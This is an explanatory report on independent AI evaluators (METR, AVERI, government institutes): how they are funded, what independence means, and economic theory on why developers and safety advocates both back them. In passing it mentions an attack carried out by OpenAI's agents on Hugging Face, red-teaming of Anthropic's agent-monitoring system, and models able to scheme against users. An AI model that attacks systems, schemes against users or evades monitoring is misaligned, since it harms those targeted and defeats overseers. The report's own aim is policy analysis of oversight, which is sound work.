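# Why AI Safety Advocates and AI Companies Both Support Independent AI Institutions, and Where Their Interests Diverge

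## Who the parties are and how independent AI institutions are paid for

Independent AI institutions are organisations outside the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some test the models. Others examine how a company runs its safety work, write the standards for such examinations, or supply academics with computing power to study AI independently. Outside evaluation was a fairly obscure occupation until September 2026, when it won support from almost every side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to place evaluators inside his company, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, and President Donald Trump encouraged AI companies to engage an external auditor as part of a voluntary accord. More than 200 researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower, signed a letter asking for standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’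 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Nobody had settled who would pay for independent evaluation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the pledges also left open how much the evaluators would see and whom they would report to. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its first such arrangement, that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

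### The parties

Safety advocates are people and organisations that press for binding rules or other outside checks on advanced AI because they think it could cause severe harm. Some, such as the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, mainly fund technical work on evaluation. Others campaign for legislation. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check developers against stated safety criteria, and it later helped draft language for a bill in Congress. Others still, such as PauseAI, want governments to stop the training of more powerful systems. An evaluator who clears a model for release does little to advance that goal, but these campaigners might still want one to verify a halt. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,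 2026) lists compliance with future promises to slow development among the things an evaluator inside a company could check.

Accountability, consumer and labour groups often want outside checks too, but for harms that are already happening. Unions worry about automated hiring and surveillance at work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, advises policymakers that a proper evaluation needs experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety as well as cybersecurity. Concerns about present harms and about catastrophic risks can lead legislators to write the same clause into a statute. In 2025 California legislators put testing requirements into both a bill against discriminatory AI decisions and legislation against catastrophic events.

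Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them), disagree about what they are endorsing. Anthropic wants pooled or public money to pay for evaluators in the long run. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for assessments to a state one, though it backed California's. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would involve no independent evaluator. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed evaluators inside companies but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most of these models run, put the responsibility on each company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that he said a firm without confidence in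 its product should not release it.

Some investors distrust both camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has questioned the independence of METR, the best-known evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve it. Anyone who shares his suspicion will see the developers' enthusiasm for evaluators as a reason to distrust the evaluators.

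### The institutions

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, and it grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation work, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its researchers measure what AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step direction) can do. More recently they have studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of such agents. In autumn 2026 it had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

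Commercial evaluators sell measurements of AI models. Vals AI, a startup that grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for particular industries. Buyers want to know how well a model does the job, and their demand shapes the work. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations look only at performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes.

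Governments run their own testing institutes. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both have relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, so public funding has not given them a right to that access. Public money also supports computing for researchers. The US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024, with contributions from companies and federal agencies. The pilot gives researchers computing time, which makes them less dependent on developers when they want to study AI, but it does not evaluate developers itself.

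The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) does not test models either. It promotes external audits and works on standards for them, but it does not want to conduct them. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, announced the nonprofit in January 2026. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the companies were working out the norms of outside testing by themselves and that they "kind of write their own rules." Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to conduct the audits, and he thinks business customers, insurers and investors could pressure AI companies to hire them even without a law.

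AVERI's list of donors shows how far the roles overlap. It includes Fathom, which campaigns for the licensing of verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards and wants compliance with them checked. AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, while METR refuses any donation that a frontier company's employee makes or directs. Both nonprofits want outside scrutiny of the same companies, and neither policy is obviously wrong, since employees who want more scrutiny of their employer are hardly acting on its behalf.

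### Testing a model, auditing a company, working inside it

In most outside evaluations so far, the developer has given the evaluator access to a model through an API, which lets an outside program send the model requests and receive its answers. The evaluator sets tasks, records what the model does and scores the results. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but not whether the developer guards the model against theft or how its staff use a version that is never released to the public.

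An audit examines the company as a whole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published with AVERI's launch, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance acting together, so an accurate test of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the company.

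They propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, in which the auditor has limited access and relies heavily on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only a level 4 audit could rule out material deception by the company, so even a good audit today assumes a fair amount of honesty from the company.

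Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site. An embedded evaluator may audit a company, but may also do much less. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, to find weaknesses. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and it was much narrower than an audit of Anthropic. Embedded work can also resemble consultancy. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026, will help debug models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives OpenAI's own researchers as Goodfire's "primary audience",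 although Goodfire will also publish findings.

### Four sources of money

In the simplest arrangement, developer-pays, the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, an arrangement it justifies by the urgency of the work and describes as temporary. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic had already proposed government or pooled funding in June. Developers can also contribute in kind. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", the units in which companies meter and sell the use of a model. Anthropic also acts as a foundation would, giving grants for outsiders to build evaluations of its users' wellbeing.

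Philanthropy pays for most of METR and for AVERI. This means the examined company isn't paying its evaluator, but donors have views too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators belong to one network, which grew on money from effective altruism. This movement tries to direct charitable giving to where it does the most good, and it has financed much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI. A donor who believes that AI may kill a great many people has no commercial reason to want a lenient report. Such a donor is more likely to bias evaluators toward certain kinds of danger and away from others. That is a reason to want donors with different views, and METR's donors, who include the Pew Charitable Trusts and traders at Jane Street, are more varied than the criticism suggests.

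Under pooled funding, several contributors pay into a common fund, so no company directly pays the evaluator that examines it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments contribute to such a fund together. METR receives grants from what are also called "pooled funds", at Longview Philanthropy and elsewhere, but these combine private donors' gifts and are therefore philanthropy. If developers paid into a fund, someone would still have to decide which evaluator examines which company.

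Governments can run an institute or pay others to do the work. METR has a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office, so a single nonprofit may have several kinds of funding. Developers have also asked for public spending. Anthropic wrote in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had argued for a larger budget for NIST. Public money frees an evaluator from depending on companies and donors but makes it depend on ministers and legislatures, whose interest in AI safety varies over time.

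### What independence can mean

People usually take an evaluator's independence to mean financial independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published the September letter, whose signatories asked that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported their minimum conditions, which are that no frontier company owns or governs the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant business with such companies, and that no payment depends on the findings. A developer could still pay an evaluator a flat fee under these conditions. Accenture's main business is helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the conditions depends on how much other work it does with the developers it examines.

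An evaluator with no financial tie to an AI company still depends on the company for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed both of the state's new laws on AI auditors, says that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This applies to METR as much as to a paid consultant, and it is probably a more serious weakness than dependence on company fees, because a donor can replace a fee but cannot grant access to a company's servers. The amount of access matters too. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved. Altman later promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme that followed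 as apparently much more restrictive.

A developer that sets the terms of access can also decide which questions an evaluator examines. Brundage and colleagues found that developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. They want auditors to choose their own measures, because even an honest evaluator may miss a problem if they only confirm results on tests the company selected. Independence in publication means that the evaluator gives the developer a chance to correct errors and remove real secrets, then decides the final text.

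The remaining sense of independence concerns staff. Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. Bak-Coleman points to Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Companies and safety researchers reasonably answer that the field has always been small and that people who have built these models are well placed to judge them. A conflict of interest is any tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour or disfavour the party it judges. Disclosure and a waiting period between jobs would reduce such conflicts, but for some years few competent evaluators will be free of them.

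### Five decisions

Safety advocates and AI companies can agree that evaluators should exist and still disagree about who pays them, who chooses them, what they may publish, what happens after a bad finding, and whether evaluation replaces law. The evidence on these questions is uneven. Tax filings and company announcements show who pays, but not what influence the payer got in return. The longest record on who chooses the evaluator comes from other industries. Siegel-Singh cites bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Outsiders rarely see the contracts that set what evaluators may publish, so the disputes that reach the press matter more as evidence than they otherwise would. The effects of a bad finding are even harder to study, because someone has to report a serious failure before anyone can see whether the company changes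 course.

People who otherwise largely agree are divided over whether the law should require outside assessment. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and are free to slow their own models down. Henry Papadatos of the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI approves of what the companies are doing but does not think goodwill is enough. Bauer-Kahan expects strong legal requirements to prevent testing for show, while Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Votes, lobbying positions and campaign money are better evidence of where the parties stand than public endorsements, since a company can praise outside evaluators and still oppose a law requiring it to admit them.

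## Theory: why safety advocates and developers can want the same institution

Economists have a well-known explanation for why companies sometimes support rules that cost them money, which Yandle (1983) set out in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle, an American economist, began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976. He found that many regulators knew a good deal of economics and that some businesses were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He had expected regulators who did not understand costs and businesses that wanted fewer rules. He came to think that industry often wants regulation for protection from competition, technological change and losses.

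### Bootleggers and Baptists

The name "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. In 1999, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* made the theory more precise by claiming that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and bootleggers spend some of their expected profits to help pass the rule. Bootleggers care a great deal about the details of a rule because the two groups do not want quite the same thing. A Baptist might have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, but a bootlegger would not have, since he would have lost his customers.

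Economists had long argued about whom regulation serves. Early writers assumed that it served the public. Capture theory predicted instead that an industry would come to control its regulator, but many groups want that control, and the theory gave no way to tell which would succeed. George Stigler answered in 1971 that small, organised groups with much to gain would usually beat a large and scattered public. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that no group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance competing demands. Yandle's account, which he calls a footnote to theirs, explains how an argument about the public good can help a private interest.

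Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in AI start-ups, used the bootleggers-and-Baptists account to argue against AI regulation in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called people who sincerely believed AI to be dangerous Baptists, and chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI companies, protecting them from competition from start-ups and freely available models, bootleggers. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the largest banks had after the financial crisis of 2008. He also suspected that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups paid them to raise the alarm.

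Yandle made a similar argument in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems, and Microsoft and Google soon publicly supported regulation. Yandle thought OpenAI could gain a first-mover advantage by helping to set the standards for everyone else. But he granted that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?"

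Even if Andreessen is right about some executives, that doesn't make the rules they support bad. One of Yandle's own examples shows why. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land. Lumber prices rose, and the company earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. Weyerhaeuser might therefore have welcomed the restrictions, but its profits don't show whether they were worth having. That depends on what the restrictions did for owls and what they cost lumber buyers.

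The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act are much easier to criticize. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups welcomed the rule. It was wasteful, and a critic could have shown this from its text without knowing who had supported it. Yandle lists the features that should raise suspicion: rules that require a particular technology instead of a result, stricter requirements for newcomers, and exemptions for whatever already exists. By the same test, a law that named one approved evaluator, or exempted models already on the market, would deserve more suspicion than a law that set a standard any competent evaluator could check.

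The pattern is also too common to be good evidence against any particular rule. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by Susan Dudley, applies the theory to her experience in government under several administrations and finds the pattern universal. If good and bad rules both attract such coalitions, finding a coalition does not help to tell them apart. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 article also leaves out voters. Legislators may regulate AI because the public is worried about it, whatever the companies want. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and only 25% rated the benefits as high.

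The R Street Institute warns that safety rules are likely to favour large AI companies, but accepts that alliances between industry and advocates "need not be cynical". An executive can believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that a rule would help the company. Unlike the bootlegger, who lost nothing from Sunday closing, a frontier developer that accepts an outside evaluation has to pay for it and might fail it. A developer that supports evaluation anyway may be sincere, may be confident of passing, or may expect the evaluation to be weak. Judging which is more likely requires looking at what the developer stands to gain.

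### What a developer gains

For developers, the most respectable benefit is credibility. Every developer claims that its models are safe, and a hospital that wants to buy one can't easily check. Insurers setting premiums and courts deciding whether a developer took reasonable care have the same problem. A favorable outside report helps because a developer with a dangerous model would find it harder to get one, so the report loses its value if careless developers can get the same result.

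Certification theory deals with this problem, and its best-known result is discouraging. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. A single certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and sellers then decide whether to pay. Lizzeri found that the certifier may profit most by disclosing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller buys a certificate that discloses nothing, buyers will pay 50 for a certified product. They will offer nothing for an uncertified one, because they will assume its seller is hiding poor quality. The certifier can then charge almost 50, which even the best sellers will pay, and take nearly all the gain without telling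 buyers anything about quality.

The certifier in this model never lies or takes bribes. The result follows from its freedom to set both the fee and the disclosure rule. Applied to AI, the model predicts that an evaluator paid by developers and without competitors will tend to certify that a company has passed, with little detail about how well. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. This probably would not carry over to AI, where evaluators have only a handful of large customers, who control their access. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, expect that AI companies would pay more to private regulators they believed would judge them favourably, in which case competition would produce leniency. They allow that companies might instead pay more for a prestigious examiner, because users would trust the result. Researchers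 have measured which of these effects is stronger in other industries.

A developer may also gain from the costs of evaluation if they weigh more on its rivals, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. Much of the cost of an audit does not depend on the company's size, since any company has to prepare documents, arrange secure access and answer the auditor's questions. A $5 million audit (another invented figure) would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% at one with sales of $50 million. The R Street Institute thinks that intense competition gives the leading companies a strong motive to use this advantage. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. It adds that large companies have already paid to organise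 themselves politically, while entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have no lobby.

This objection is stronger against a licence for all AI systems, like the one Altman seemed to be asking for in 2023, than against evaluation of the most capable models. A law can exempt companies below a certain size, so that nearly every company that pays for an audit is large. The audit requirement would still burden a company about to cross the threshold. A developer that wanted to hurt small rivals would have to oppose the exemption, and outsiders could see that.

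Other developers might want a check that binds their competitors equally. Safety precautions take time, and a company that takes them alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law requiring the same precautions of everyone removes that disadvantage. This motive differs from wanting to raise rivals' costs, though people often confuse the two, because a developer with this motive would be content with a rule that cost every company the same. The public might also gain from such a rule.

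The company benefit that is most troubling for advocates is forestalling, in which a company adopts voluntary measures to make binding law less likely or weaker. The R Street Institute says companies get involved in regulation early because they expect costlier rules if they stay out. The value of forestalling is the cost of the law multiplied by the reduction in its chance of passing, so a voluntary programme can be worth paying for even if it lowers that chance only slightly. The programme can also affect what a law requires, because a legislator who needs a bill quickly may copy it and omit the same things the companies did.

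### What an advocate gains

An independent institution can give advocates information they lack. People outside a frontier developer know little about its unreleased models or how it uses them, and an evaluator may find out whether a particular danger is real. A finding that it isn't should also be valuable, since advocates can then give that danger less of their time.

They also get evidence for later laws. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, criticizes the present state of evaluation but regards evaluation as essential. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, he argues that policymakers need a trustworthy way to measure how capable or risky a model is wherever they want obligations to depend on it. The other available measures are inaccurate, so a law that relied on them would tend to hold up harmless progress, and its opponents could easily attack it for that.

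A working evaluation at one company sets a precedent that legislators can use to require the same of every developer. Companies can object to mandatory outside evaluation on the grounds that evaluators would leak secrets, delay releases or fail to understand the systems. These objections are harder to maintain once an evaluator has worked inside a company without any of this happening.

Evaluation also brings money and jobs to people in the advocates' own field, a less flattering gain that Andreessen was right to raise. Leicht observes that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy organisations that campaign for evaluation, so the campaigners are in effect seeking work for their sister organisations. His example is Dan Hendrycks, a Californian leader in AI safety who helped draft a state bill while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually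 resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

An advocate with such an interest may still be right about evaluation, as a developer may, but opponents can exploit that interest. Leicht would like evaluators to become ordinary companies that are less attached to a cause, with government institutes and civil society groups that have no stake in the evaluation business commissioning their work. The company being evaluated would not be the customer, so Lizzeri's problem would not arise in its original form.

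### Paying private regulators, and regulating too weakly

Several economists and computer scientists have built models of AI regulation. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments set safety targets and license private regulators to ensure that companies meet them. Fathom now proposes a similar system for independent verification organisations. Bova and colleagues asked how a government should pay such regulators.

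In their model, each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good methods of detection. A company can be always safe, always reckless, or conditional, behaving safely only if it sees that its regulator has invested. Reckless companies develop AI faster and are more likely to win the market, but they risk a disaster. The most interesting cases fall in the "dilemma zone", where society would be better off if companies were safe but competition pushes them to be reckless. Fifty regulators and fifty companies learn by copying successful peers and occasionally trying a strategy at random. Investing leaves a regulator 1 unit worse off. In the main example, regulators that invest catch 60% of reckless companies, while those that don't catch none.

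Bova and colleagues found that it does not work to pay regulators a bounty for each reckless company they catch. Conditional companies behave well when a regulator has invested, so that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1, while a regulator that has not invested breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become reckless again. A larger bounty does not help against conditional companies, since there is still nobody to catch.

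The paper recommends that the government pay every regulator by default and take the money back if the regulator misses recklessness it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator that invests ends up 0.2 ahead when it faces conditional companies. One that doesn't invest loses its payment and ends up with 0. Many regulators then invest, and more companies in the dilemma zone behave safely. Some regulators still become complacent once companies are behaving well, so the improvement is incomplete. The scheme also punishes some risk-taking that society would prefer to allow, though much less than a government regulator with the same detection rate would.

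Bova and colleagues assume that the government can monitor AI companies independently and discover what private regulators miss. A government that licensed private evaluators to avoid building its own expertise could not apply the recommended scheme. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out regulatory capture. They note that a company might find ways to reward regulators for approving its systems, and that if being first to market is valuable enough, those rewards could exceed anything the government offers. They think this could be worse than no regulation, because it would discourage decision makers from acting when they needed to. They argue, but do not show, that having many private regulators might make collusion harder.

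Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a different relationship, between a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for clients such as hospitals or law firms. The general developer first decides how much to spend on performance and how much on safety. The specialist then adds to both, and the companies share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

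A minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. In the paper's simplest example, each unregulated company contributes 0.25 to safety and the product reaches 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.4, then by the paper's formulas the general developer's profit from safety would be 0.1875 if it kept contributing 0.25. If it contributes nothing, the specialist must supply the whole 0.4 and the general developer earns 0.2. It therefore contributes nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The paper proves that some weak minimum has this effect in every game of this type in which the unregulated companies would have invested in both safety and performance.

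Regulating both companies can have the opposite effect. In the same example, the best combination of requirements makes the general developer contribute 0.5 and the specialist bring the total to 1. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company was willing to spend more on safety if the other did the same, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues describe the law as a commitment device that makes the promise enforceable.

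This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a developer can sincerely want to be regulated for the sake of its own profit. But the two companies in the model are partners who share revenue. Competing developers would also have to worry about losing customers to each other, and Laufer and colleagues leave the effects of competition to future work. The model also assumes that the regulator already knows how safe the product is, while in practice an evaluator would have to find out.

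### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these gains combine and why the design of an evaluation matters. The two parties' totals measure different things, so they cannot be added together. Suppose a developer gains 40 in credibility from being evaluated. The evaluation also lowers by 0.1 the chance of a law that would lose the developer 200, which adds a gain of 20. The audit costs 5. There is a 0.2 chance of a bad finding, in which case the developer loses 50 if the finding stays confidential, 150 if the evaluator publishes it, and 400 if the evaluator can stop the release. An advocate values the information from these three designs at 5, 30 and 60, and loses 20 in each case because the law is less likely to pass.

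| | Confidential report | Published report | Evaluator can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's credibility | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Developer's gain from forestalling | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Cost of the audit | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Expected cost of a bad finding | −10 | −30 | −80 |
| Developer's total | +45 | +25 | −25 |
| Advocate's gain in information | +5 | +30 | +60 |
| Advocate's loss from forestalling | −20 | −20 | −20 |
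| Advocate's total | −15 | +10 | +40 |

An evaluator that publishes its report but cannot stop a release is the only arrangement that leaves both parties better off, though it is neither party's first choice. The developer would rather keep the report confidential, and the advocate would rather the evaluator could stop a release. Both can therefore praise independent evaluation in public and then disagree about almost every clause of the contract.

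The developer's decision depends heavily on its opinion of its own model. If it thought the chance of a bad finding was 0.1 instead of 0.2, an evaluator with stopping power would leave it with +15, and it would accept one. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a developer expects problems with its model, though it might also mean that the developer doesn't trust the evaluator to judge the model correctly.

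Assuming that a confidential report earns as much credibility as a published one is generous. If customers gave no credit to a report they could not read, the developer's total for confidentiality would fall from 45 to 5. It would then prefer to publish, which suggests that demanding customers can help bring about the publication that the advocate wants. But because the total for confidentiality is still positive, a developer could find it worthwhile to commission an evaluation that convinced no customer, as long as it made legislators less likely to act.

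The developer gains and the advocate loses when evaluation makes the law less likely, so their agreement depends heavily on the size of this effect. If evaluation lowered the chance of the law by 0.2, the advocate's total from a published report would be −10, and no design would suit both parties. If evaluation had no effect on the law, both would gain from either a published or a confidential report. If evaluation raised the chance of the law by 0.1, the developer's total from a published report would be −15, and it would agree only to a confidential one. Whether evaluation hinders or helps legislation is therefore the most important thing to find out about it, and advocates disagree on this.

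### Whether evaluation crowds out law

Some campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) believe that evaluation has done more harm than good. They argue that a test reduces danger only if someone has to act on a bad result, so evaluation is of little use without a law that restricts dangerous models. Such a law needs campaigners, but evaluation attracts many of the same people and much of the same money, and it is more comfortable work because nobody has to quarrel with the companies. Evaluators who want to keep their access to models also have reason to stay quiet, and a legislator may take their silence as a sign that nothing is badly wrong.

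The campaigners have a deeper objection about the burden of proof. If an evaluator has to show that a model is dangerous before anyone will restrict it, the developer may proceed until someone does. The campaigners would prefer the developer to have to prove that its work is safe. Tests for dangerous abilities cannot supply that proof, because failing to find a danger does not show that there is none.

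Defenders of evaluation reply that it produces the evidence laws need. A legislature cannot easily require a test that nobody knows how to run, and it can give an existing organisation legal powers more quickly than it can create a competent one. American drug regulation grew roughly in this order. Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, decades after the country first had a drug regulator. Defenders also doubt that voters and legislators would accept a ban today, and think a law requiring evaluation is more achievable.

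The reply is convincing about the technical work but less so about money and attention, because a legislature can get good tests without every talented person in the field writing them. How much evaluation has diverted from the campaign for a ban depends on what the funders and staff of evaluation would otherwise have done. Many of them would probably not have joined such a campaign, so their work on evaluation took nothing from it. Better tests also will not settle who should bear the burden of proof. A law could require developers to prove safety and still rely on independent evaluators to check the proof.

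Leicht's subtler worry is that alarming results can serve the developer. Evidence that a model can scheme against its users or help carry out a cyberattack is also evidence that the model is powerful. A company that tells investors it is close to building human-level AI may welcome an outsider's confirmation. It can encourage such results by choosing which evaluators get access and which findings to feature in its system card, the report it publishes with a model. Evaluators have their own reasons to go along with this. Journalists are interested in what a new model can do, and a behavior that appears in 1% of trials makes nearly as good a headline as one that appears in 50%. This incentive resembles the bounty in the model of Bova and colleagues, who warn that a reputation for catching failures can work like a payment for catching them.

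The public may then get used to alarming results. If a developer publishes a worrying finding, releases the model anyway, and nothing terrible happens, the next finding carries less weight. Leicht gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. If o1 caused no serious damage, opponents of regulation could say that evaluators had worried about it for nothing and that legislators should not listen to them next time. Leicht argues that if the results show serious danger, releasing the models is a scandal and evaluators should say so. If the results show only where the technology is heading, presenting them dramatically wastes credibility that evaluators will need later. When he wrote, he thought they showed only where the technology was heading. That view is harder to maintain in late 2026, after METR and Redwood Research have investigated an attack that OpenAI's agents actually carried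 out.

One can again reply that evaluation produces the evidence laws need, and Leicht largely agrees, since he wants better evaluation, not less. He proposes that evaluators, or some neutral body, attach a clear recommendation to their results, ranging from not releasing the model at all to releasing it without limits. They would also state whether a result concerns the model tested or the direction of AI progress. Anyone could later check whether the warning was justified. If a company released a model against a published recommendation, legislators would also have a specific reason to act, which a vague expression of concern does not give them.

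This only works if the recommendation is public. In the worked example, publication lowers the developer's expected payoff by an additional 20, and an explicit recommendation against release would presumably lower it more than an ordinary bad finding. The evaluations that would best support a future law are therefore among those that developers have the most reason to resist.

### What theory predicts and cannot show

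These theories make predictions that can be checked against records of behaviour. Developers should support evaluation less as evaluators gain the power to publish findings and stop releases, and developers who expect a bad finding should resist most. Evaluators whom developers choose and pay should disclose less than other evaluators. A developer that mainly wants to prevent legislation should support voluntary evaluation more when a strict bill looks likely to pass, and should oppose making the same evaluation a legal requirement. A developer that mainly wants to constrain its competitors should support the requirement if it covers everyone. If it wants to burden smaller rivals, it should also oppose exempting them.

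Theory cannot establish how large these effects are, because their sizes depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as the chance that an evaluation changes a vote in Congress. Nor can it distinguish between motives that lead to the same choice. In the worked example, a developer with no interest in forestalling a law would still gain 5 from a published report. It would sign the same contract as a developer that wanted the report mainly for that purpose, and the two might well make identical public statements.

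## Experiments and statistical studies from industries where the examined party pays

AI companies have undergone too few outside evaluations to test statistically whether evaluators disclose less when developers choose and pay them. But examined parties pay their examiners in many other industries, and researchers have studied the results among pollution auditors, bond-rating agencies, expert witnesses, drug researchers and charities. In some studies the researchers decided who would work for whom, which makes cause and effect fairly clear. In others they compared arrangements that companies had made for their own reasons, and those reasons may explain part of the findings.

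### Choosing, paying and re-hiring an examiner

Under developer-pays, a company chooses its examiner, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again. Reformers can take away one of these powers and leave the others. For instance, if a common fund paid the fee but the company still picked the examiner, a reputation for leniency would still bring an examiner work.

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose all three powers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and most hired and paid a private firm to do it. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. They were probably still skipping some of the measurements, because plants paid about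 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them.

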